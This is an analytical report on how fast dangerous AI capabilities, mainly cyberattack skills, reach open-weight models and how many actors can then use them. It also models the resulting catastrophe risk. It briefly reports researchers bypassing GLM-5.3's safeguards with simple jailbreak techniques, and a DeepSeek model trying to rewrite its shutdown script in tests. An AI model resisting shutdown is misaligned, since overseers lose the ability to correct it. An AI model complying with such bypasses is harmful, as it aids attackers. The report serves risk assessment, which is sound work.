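These open models were also catching up with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

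Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August provides part of the answer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks without human help. They were writing on behalf of Anthropic, a competitor, but Z.ai's own figures are consistent with their finding. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). CAISI, using its own version of the test, had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 21.4 for GLM-5.2.

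That would make the lag less than five months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on Epoch's cyber index, and the best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. Epoch's estimate is the better guide because it rests on several tests rather than one that the developer chose to report.

| Measurement | Test | Lag |
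|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Comparison of 17 tests, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 tests, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General scale | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber scale | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
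| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The safest guess seems to be that a dangerous capability becomes downloadable six to ten months after it appears in a closed model, if developers have no reason to train models for public tests of it. For cyberattack capabilities, four to seven months fits the evidence better.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Epoch notes that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and its index includes only models with enough public test results. Anthropic, for instance, gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams at first. A laboratory may also use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. The time until a capability becomes downloadable is therefore longer when counted from the day it first exists than from the day it goes on sale.

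The longer lag is the relevant one for the correction premise, because the danger begins when the first actor has the system. But the extra months help society only if the laboratory tells somebody what it has built, because organizations such as power companies can't prepare for a capability they don't know about.

These methods are also limited as forecasts, because researchers can time a catch-up only after it has happened. The four-month figure means that the best open models in early 2026 were about as good as the best closed models from four months earlier. Open models could take more or less time to match today's best closed models.

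### On a home computer

The best open models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch lists no later estimate, but its general index allows a rough check.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B, the small model from February 2026 that equalled a much larger DeepSeek model, scored about 145 in Epoch AI's May data. Anthropic's flagship from exactly a year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 142, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147. Compressed to four bits each, the Qwen model's 35 billion parameters take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on the largest consumer graphics cards. Epoch scored the version that Alibaba hosts, and compression can reduce accuracy somewhat, but a wait of about a year still looks right.

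### What changes on the day of release

Once a model's weights are published, other actors can get its capabilities by running it instead of training their own model. At the slow historical rate, with compute needs falling threefold a year, better methods alone would take more than 12 years to bring the cost of a training run from $100 million down to $100. Publishing the weights can reduce the cost of getting the capability by that much in a day. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with the closed Claude models used for comparison.

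More serious work costs only a little more. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, and legal conditions on their use are a poor substitute. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports, for example, that Moonshot requires large-scale commercial users of Kimi K3 to buy a licence. That requirement helps Moonshot collect money from a cloud company, but it does not stop a criminal who already has the file.

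The developer's safeguards are also weaker once the weights are released. A developer who hosts a model can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but these run on the developer's machines and are not part of the download. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, though users can remove them.

Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten trials where CAISI asked it to develop working attacks without saying that the purpose was criminal. Z.ai added more safeguards to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues still got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

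The missing filters matter for models that resist shutdown as well as for criminal misuse. In tests by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters running and in 40% without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model runs it without those filters unless they build their own.

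### How much do open developers depend on closed ones?

If open developers match closed models mainly by training on those models' answers, a method called distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by blocking their access. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. The campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that three Chinese laboratories badly wanted its models' answers, but they don't show how much worse the laboratories' own models would have been without them.

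Developers that trail the leaders have outgrown one kind of dependence on them before. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their models on Llama, which Meta had published with open weights. A little more than two years later, DeepSeek released R1, which Stanford HAI uses to show that the best Chinese models did not rely on American ones for long. R1 ended the need for American weights, but not necessarily the need for American models' outputs.

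GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. When a computer can check the result, as it can with most code, the model doesn't need another model's answers to learn from. But Z.ai also relied on artificially generated practice environments, which a closed model could have helped to make.

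Judging by the dates, Z.ai seems not to have needed Mythos Preview in particular, since ordinary customers could not use it. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-5.5, with safeguards, since 23 April, so Z.ai could have learned from a closed model of similar strength. The evidence is about equally consistent with Z.ai depending moderately on closed models and not depending on them at all.

If closed developers completely stopped distillation of their models, followers would have to produce more of their own training data, and the lag would probably lengthen. Followers would still reach the same capabilities eventually, because compute needs fell sixfold a year even in the estimate by Ho and co-authors that tried to leave out distilled models. They could also distil the best open-weight models, and nobody can cut off access to those. A block would therefore delay the spread of new capabilities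 but would not affect those that are already downloadable.

A complete block is also hard to imagine while closed developers make their money by selling their models' answers. Keeping a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, works better than banning accounts, but the developer gives up most of the revenue.

### Are open developers closing up?

Some developers that used to publish their models' weights now keep some models closed. Meta's Llama models did more than most to establish the practice of publishing weights, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. The leading Chinese developers have begun to delay or restrict some releases for safety reasons, but they still publish weights.

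Developers of open-weight models have commercial reasons to keep publishing their weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's chips would allow. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

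Z.ai was more hesitant a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Given how easily Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards a month later, the delay seems to have achieved little beyond postponing the release.

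DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 with a written policy. It gives each new model a separate rating, on three levels, for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety tests |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
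| At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety |

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters it uses on its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is an improvement, because people who download the model will run it without those filters. The company also says it remains committed to open weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

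The policy has a weakness even if DeepSeek keeps to it, because the lowest level depends on what other developers have already published. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at cyberattack than any open-weight model, and the committee refuses to release it. Three months later a rival publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek's model now falls into the lowest level and needs only the usual tests, although it is as dangerous as before. This makes some sense, since one more copy of an available ability adds less risk than the first. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least cautious one would determine which abilities the others could release after only the usual tests.

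MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its new M4 model and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run *Global Times* article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax had found that M4 could break some published encryption schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure. Other developers are becoming more open. Alibaba, which kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, promised in July to publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8.

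The Chinese government could stop the country's developers from releasing open weights, but by August it had not decided whether to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Beijing habitually insists on both openness and control.

Without such an order, the lag depends on whichever capable developer is most willing to publish. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all published the weights of large models since mid-2025. If three of them waited a year before each release, the fourth could still keep the lag at a few months.

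## How many actors can then reach the capability?

Falling training costs add actors gradually, as more of them can afford to train a model with the capability, while openly releasing a model's weights can add a large number in one day. Only the gradual increase can be described by a formula. The formula is rough, but it shows which quantities matter.

### From a price to a number of actors

Suppose the number of actors able to spend more than c dollars on training a model is proportional to c^−a. The exponent a describes how quickly the number of actors rises as the required budget falls. If the price of a training run falls to a tenth, ten times as many actors can afford it if a is 1, but only about three times as many if a is 0.5.

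If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g in a year, from c to c/g, the number of actors who can afford it grows from K × c^−a to K × (c/g)^−a, where K is a constant. The number is therefore multiplied by g^a. With the slow historical rate of g = 3 and a = 1, it triples every year. With Scher's median of g = 16 and a = 0.5, it quadruples. The table shows these and the other two combinations, starting from five actors.

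| Yearly fall in price (g) | Exponent (a) | Yearly growth in actors | Actors after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.5 | 1.7 times | 26 |
| 3 times | 1 | 3 times | 135 |
| 16 times | 0.5 | 4 times | 320 |
| 16 times | 1 | 16 times | 20,480 |

Developers rarely publish their budgets, so *a* is hard to measure, but counts of models give a rough estimate. If N models in a year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one, the same kind of curve gives 10^*a* = N. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a historical median of 3 such models a year, which makes *a* about 0.5. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 14 to 16 a year, which makes *a* about 1.2. One company often trains several of the largest models, so the exponent is probably lower for companies than for models.

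The formula assumes a is the same at every price, which is doubtful. In Epoch AI's projection for 2030, lowering the threshold from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP only about doubles the number of models, so a would be around a third at that level. The formula also assumes that budgets stay fixed while prices fall. If every budget instead grew by a factor of h each year, the number of actors would grow by a factor of (g × h)^a each year.

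The least realistic assumption is that everyone who can pay can also train the model. In the last row of the table, a run that first cost $100 million costs about $24,000 by the third year. Far more than 20,480 organisations have $24,000, so something other than money must limit how many can train the model.

### What an open release changes

The formula is a poor guide to how many actors can get a capability once the weights are published. If publishing them cuts the price from $100 million to around $100, the formula with an a of 1 gives five million actors instead of five. But nobody has shown that the curve for training budgets continues down to household spending, and the new price is for running a model, which takes different hardware and skills from training one.

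Open-weight models also often catch up within six months, before cheaper training has added many actors. If the number of actors triples each year, five become only about nine in that time. When a developer publishes a model with the capability, the release therefore adds far more actors than cheaper training does. Cheaper training matters most for capabilities that every developer keeps closed, but it also makes them less likely to stay closed, because each additional developer who reaches the capability might publish it.

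### Models, developers and users

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have passed that level. Only 12 developers made the 33 models, and 19 of those came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

GPT-4 was the earliest model on the list, so the number of developers went from one to 12 in a little over two years, roughly tripling each year. A growth rate starting from a single company is unreliable, though. The list also uses a fixed amount of compute rather than the fixed capability in the formula. DeepSeek isn't on the list, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a few months later, far outscored GPT-4 with less than a fifth of the compute. The number of developers able to match GPT-4 is therefore higher than 12.

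Forecasts have the same limitation. Kumar and Manning expected 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads across more developers.

Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and there is little newer evidence to check them against. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold used in EU law, in the following months. This is consistent with rapid growth, but it is an expectation rather than a count of models.

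The counts are least complete well below the frontier, where falling costs add the most actors. Epoch AI's projections cover "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had their own compute estimate. A model that only repeats what the leaders did years earlier is unlikely to count as notable, even if it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

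These numbers count models, not actors. Further training doesn't add a model to the tally, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals isn't counted. A closed service that a single company can switch off counts the same as a model file on thousands of computers.

Assessing the correction premise therefore requires separate estimates of the number of developers and users. In mid-2025, at least a dozen developers could train a model at GPT-4's level from scratch, and the number must be higher now. Many more actors can run an open-weight model at that level, and nobody keeps a register of them.

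### Why the frontier stays small

The largest model of early 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Five years later, developers had trained hundreds of models with at least a third as much compute. But the largest, xAI's Grok 3, took about 1,500 times as much as GPT-3, and very few developers could afford that.

A laboratory can reach a given capability while falling further behind the leaders, because the leaders' budgets rise while the price of old capabilities falls. Suppose a laboratory has a constant budget of $10 million for a training run, and the best model currently costs $100 million to train. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, matching it will cost $3.7 million after three years, which the laboratory can easily afford. If the cost of training the best new model meanwhile grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, it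 will reach $4.3 billion. The laboratory will then be able to match the older model, but its budget will have fallen from a tenth of the cost of the best model to about a four-hundredth.

The leaders' actual spending is growing at about the pace in this example. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending covers running models for customers as well as training new ones.

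Kumar and Manning expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest to stay at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, while the total above a fixed threshold keeps climbing. Epoch AI found that the number of models this close to the frontier had grown by 11% a year since 2010, compared with 18% for notable models in general. So even if the list of leading companies stays short and stable, many actors may have passed an older threshold.

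### Chips, data and staff

A rich actor can still be short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a chip shortage is mostly a barrier to reaching the frontier. A fixed capability needs fewer chips each year for the same reason that it costs less. The 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three months. After a year of threefold progress, the same 1,000 chips could train an equally good model in about one month.

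Data is harder to judge because developers disclose little about it. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it did not disclose how much training data it had used or how it had collected and labelled that data, according to NVIDIA (2026). An actor can run or fine-tune the model without this information, but to train an equivalent from scratch, they must assemble the data independently or get some of it by distilling a stronger model.

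Skilled staff may be the hardest of the three to obtain. The number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In the short run, this growth makes experts scarcer elsewhere, since the laboratories can outbid most employers. Over time, it also increases the number of people who could leave and train a large model somewhere else.

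Published software also lets people use the work of a few experts without having their skills. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot released three of the tools it had used along with K3's weights. One divides a very large model efficiently among many chips, another speeds up part of the model's arithmetic, and the third provides practice environments for training agents. An outside programmer then made the second tool faster on H100 chips. The team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, reports in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that it checked these improvements on newer chips within a day and added them to its own version. A user gets all of this work by typing one command.

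### Can AI agents replace the staff?

If AI systems could do the work of a model-building team, the staff barrier would largely become another computing cost and would fall as computing costs fell. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems can replace some specialists but not yet a whole team.

The best example comes from K3. Training a large model efficiently depends on kernels, the small programs that do its arithmetic on the chips, and few engineers write them well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation. In a separate test that 吕 describes, K3 had 24 hours to improve four kernels without help. It cut one kernel's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds and reduced the running times of two others by 55% and 74%.

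These are Moonshot's own results for a product it sells, but the claim is plausible because kernel optimization suits AI agents unusually well. An agent can time each version, keep the fastest and repeat this overnight. It gets much slower and less certain feedback when it chooses training data or works out why a month-long run went wrong.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI does research and data analysis rather than training large models, so the result applies only partly to teams that train them. A small team with good agents can probably now do what a much larger team did a few years ago, especially if it follows a published recipe, but it still needs people who can tell when the agents are wrong.

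Anyone who can run K3 can also use its kernel skills. An open release can therefore help actors train and modify other models, as well as giving them the released model's own capabilities.

### The hardware to run Kimi K3

The memory needed to run K3 is also a barrier. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory, because any parameter may be needed for the next token. The weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, about 24 times as much as those of gpt-oss-120b.

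According to vLLM, one copy of Kimi K3 barely fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the previous B200 chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for running it on 32 of the older H200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, but that is for efficiency, and an actor with one purpose and no customers can accept a slower system.

These machines are expensive to buy but fairly cheap to rent for a short time. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, using discounted chips that a cloud company can reclaim at short notice. At that rate, a full day costs about $1,500 and a month about $46,000. Hardware costs prevent most individuals from running K3 for long, but they stop few companies and hardly any governments.

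Kimi K3 is far cheaper to run when many people use the same chips at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the shared cost at about $0.10 per million tokens (word fragments). An actor who wants privacy has to pay for a whole machine that mostly sits idle. This gives society some protection, because anyone who wants the lower price has to go through a host who can see their requests and refuse them.

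### The falling price of use

That protection weakens as the price of running a given capability falls. *The Price of Progress* found that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, based on the models that offered the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025. It measured the cost of completing a whole test rather than the price per token, because newer models often write much more text to answer the same question.

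An earlier Epoch AI estimate was much higher, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. The later, lower range is the better guide because the earlier estimate measured the price per token, which leaves out the extra text, and its fastest declines were recent and might not last.

Part of that decline came from companies cutting their profit margins, and part from better chips. *The Price of Progress* looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host in competition with others, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. This remaining decline should continue even if chip prices stop falling.

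Prices also fell fastest for the most recent capabilities. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, their prices will fall fastest soon after they appear, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

The newest models are an exception, as they are for training costs. The cost of running frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a similar divide in prices per token, which halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but showed no clear decline for flagship models.

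K3's hardware requirements will probably not limit who can reach its capabilities for long either. Models small enough for a home graphics card have been matching the frontier after about a year, so one of them could equal K3 by the middle of 2027. Almost anyone can already afford capabilities that run on such a card or cost a few dollars per attempt on a rented machine. Further price falls will add few new actors for those capabilities, but they will let each actor make many more attempts.

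## What does a growing number of actors do to the risk?

Each new actor adds a chance of catastrophe. The total depends heavily on whether society faces that chance once or again every year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have been the first to name the distinction between state and step risks, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A step risk comes from moving into a new state and ends once people get through the transition. A state risk comes from being in a state and lasts as long as the state does. Asteroids are a state risk. If nobody deflects them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen.

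A single correction would be enough for a step risk, but a state risk must be corrected for as long as the state lasts. If the dangerous state is that many actors can run this system, the correction must keep covering all of them.

Writers on existential risk often treat AI as a step risk, meaning that the total risk jumps once, when the first superintelligent AI arrives, and then stops rising. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains that if this AI has harmful goals, the catastrophe happens soon after it arrives. If its goals are good, it is not itself a danger, and it is powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe. But this depends on the first safe system stopping the unsafe ones that other people build. If it only does its owner's work, everyone else remains as likely to cause a catastrophe as before.

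### The arithmetic of many actors

Let N(t) be the number of capable actors in year t, and let h(t) be the per-actor hazard, the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in that year. One actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − h. If the actors fail independently of one another, all N get through with probability (1 − h)^N. To survive for several years, society needs this to happen every year, so the yearly probabilities multiply. When h is small, 1 − h is almost exactly e^−h, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The chance of surviving T years is therefore

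S(T) = exp(−[N(1)h(1) + N(2)h(2) + … + N(T)h(T)]).

The sum in square brackets is the cumulative risk. It isn't a probability and can be greater than 1.

The table starts with five actors, each with a hazard of 0.1% a year. That figure is illustrative because nobody has measured the real hazard.

| Number of actors | Hazard per actor | Survival after 10 years | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
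| Stays at five | Stays at 0.1% | 95% | Falls towards zero |
| Doubles each year | Stays at 0.1% | 0.6% | Falls towards zero |
| Doubles each year | Halves each year | 95% | Falls towards zero |
| Doubles each year | Falls to a third each year | 98.5% | Settles near 98.5% |

If the number of actors doubles every year and each actor's hazard stays the same, there are 2,560 actors in the tenth year and the cumulative risk reaches 5.1. About half of that comes from the tenth year alone. The chance of survival is still 86% after five years, so several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that society had the problem under control.

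If each actor's hazard halves whenever the number of actors doubles, the combined hazard, N × h, stays at 0.5% a year. The chance of survival is 61% after a century and falls to 50% after about 139 years. Society as a whole is no safer after ten years, even though each actor is a thousand times safer than at the start.

If each actor's hazard instead falls to a third of its previous value each year, the combined hazard shrinks by a third a year. The cumulative risk is then 0.005 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …), which never exceeds 0.015.

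In one of the earlier estimates, the number of actors that can afford to train a model triples every year. At that rate, the hazard per actor would have to fall by more than two-thirds every year for the combined hazard to shrink. An open release is harder to offset because it adds actors all at once. If 200 organisations download a model that only five actors had before, the hazard per actor would have to fall 41-fold that day to keep the combined hazard unchanged.

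### Does the risk ever stop adding up?

Long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative risk stays finite over unlimited time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives this condition for civilisation as a whole, and one of its examples has the same structure as N × h. Dangerous technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, and safety measures reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If k is less than 1, the cumulative risk is finite. If k is greater than 1, catastrophe is eventually certain, even when k is below 2 and the hazard falls every year. So h has to fall faster than N grows, and falling only slightly faster may not be enough.

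The difference can take a very long time to matter, though. In the borderline case, where k equals 1, a combined hazard that starts at 0.5% gives less than a 4% chance of catastrophe in the first thousand years. For decisions made now, the size of the sum over the next few decades matters more than whether it eventually converges.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to buy more safety. The hazard can still rise for a while before falling. But in their model, a single planner chooses the safety policy for everyone. With many independent actors there is no such planner, and one country's willingness to pay for safety may do little to reduce the risk from a laboratory elsewhere.

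### Sotos's model of short-lived civilisations

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies almost the same formula to engineered germs. Sotos, a physician, wanted to estimate how long technological civilisations last, because short lifetimes might explain why astronomers have found no others. In the model, E people or groups each control a way to end civilisation, and each has probability P of using it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

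Sotos puts E, the number of people who could end civilisation, at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He acknowledges that far fewer of them engineer organisms. But if 10,000 people could end civilisation and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of it happening within ten years would be about 1%.

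Most of these calculations keep E constant. When Sotos lets E grow by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. If E doubled every year, the same formula would give a median of less than nine years. Sotos warns that unlimited exponential growth soon becomes absurd, but E would grow only about 400-fold in that time, for example from five actors to 2,000.

The search gives a rough upper limit on the number of people with relevant skills, but Sotos had no data for P and tried different values. The model also leaves out near misses. An attack that failed or did limited damage could frighten governments into acting, which would lower the chance of a worse one. The model's survival times are therefore too short, at least for dangers that give some warning.

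### People who would do it on purpose

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to think that h will not fall to zero without extraordinary measures. Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes radically, through far stronger policing of individuals, far stronger global governance, or both. He defines devastation, roughly, as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts more than a decade.

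Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but some would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or as part of an extortion attempt. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it.

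If exactly one person in a million would use a dangerous AI model for an attack, a random group of five people has a 1-in-200,000 chance of including at least one such person. The chance rises to 63% for a group of one million and 99% for a group of five million. But the people who obtain a dangerous model are not a random sample, because somebody planning an attack has more reason than most to look for one.

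The number of actors matters less if a catastrophe requires many separate attacks. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. The survival formula applies to dangers like the germ, where one success is enough. For the electricity-grid example, it would give the chance that at least one grid goes down, which is far higher than the chance that hundreds do.

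In the formula, halving every actor's hazard halves the cumulative risk. Bostrom, however, estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. His estimate is lower because nobody knows how many attackers a future catastrophe would need, and he treats scales of one, ten, a hundred and several thousand as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which is a narrow range when the possibilities cover several powers of ten.

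Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance. History gives some support to his doubt, since the nuclear bomb turned out to be very hard to make and only nine states have one. But it is hard to make because it requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A downloaded model requires no comparable material, although an attack planned with its help might.

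### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

A large number of actors can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everyone. Each member estimates how good or bad the action would be, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. A single member who is too optimistic is enough for the action to go ahead, so the errors don't cancel out.

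If p is the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's true value is −1 and the standard deviation of the error in judging it is 1, a lone actor misjudges it as good about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. With 12, the number of developers that had trained a model on GPT-4's scale by mid-2025, it is 87%.

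Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because any developer with the capability can do it without the others' agreement. Competition probably makes a harmful release more likely than in the theoretical model, where everyone cares only about the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share information, hold a vote, or demand stronger evidence of benefit as the group gets larger. One of their historical examples is the farmer Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

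They also concede that acting alone has often turned out well, as with scientists and whistleblowers who defied the authorities of their time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against treating such independence as a problem. The historical record is a good reason not to demand consensus for every decision, but it is less reassuring about irreversible catastrophes because it contains only mistakes that civilisation survived.

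The size of the effect also depends on how independent the errors are. AI developers read much of the same research and can test one another's published models, so 12 developers may amount to only a few independent judgements. Even four independent judgements would be enough for the 50% figure.

### Failures that happen together

The survival formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Suppose 200 organisations run the same downloaded model, and each has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 18%. If they all come from the same hidden fault and happen under the same conditions, either every copy fails or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is 0.1%.

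For a given h, shared faults therefore make a first catastrophe less likely than the formula implies, but harder to contain, because 200 systems fail at once. Deliberate attacks can also cluster. Bostrom expects the first use of a new destructive technology to give other people the idea, which would make another attack more likely.

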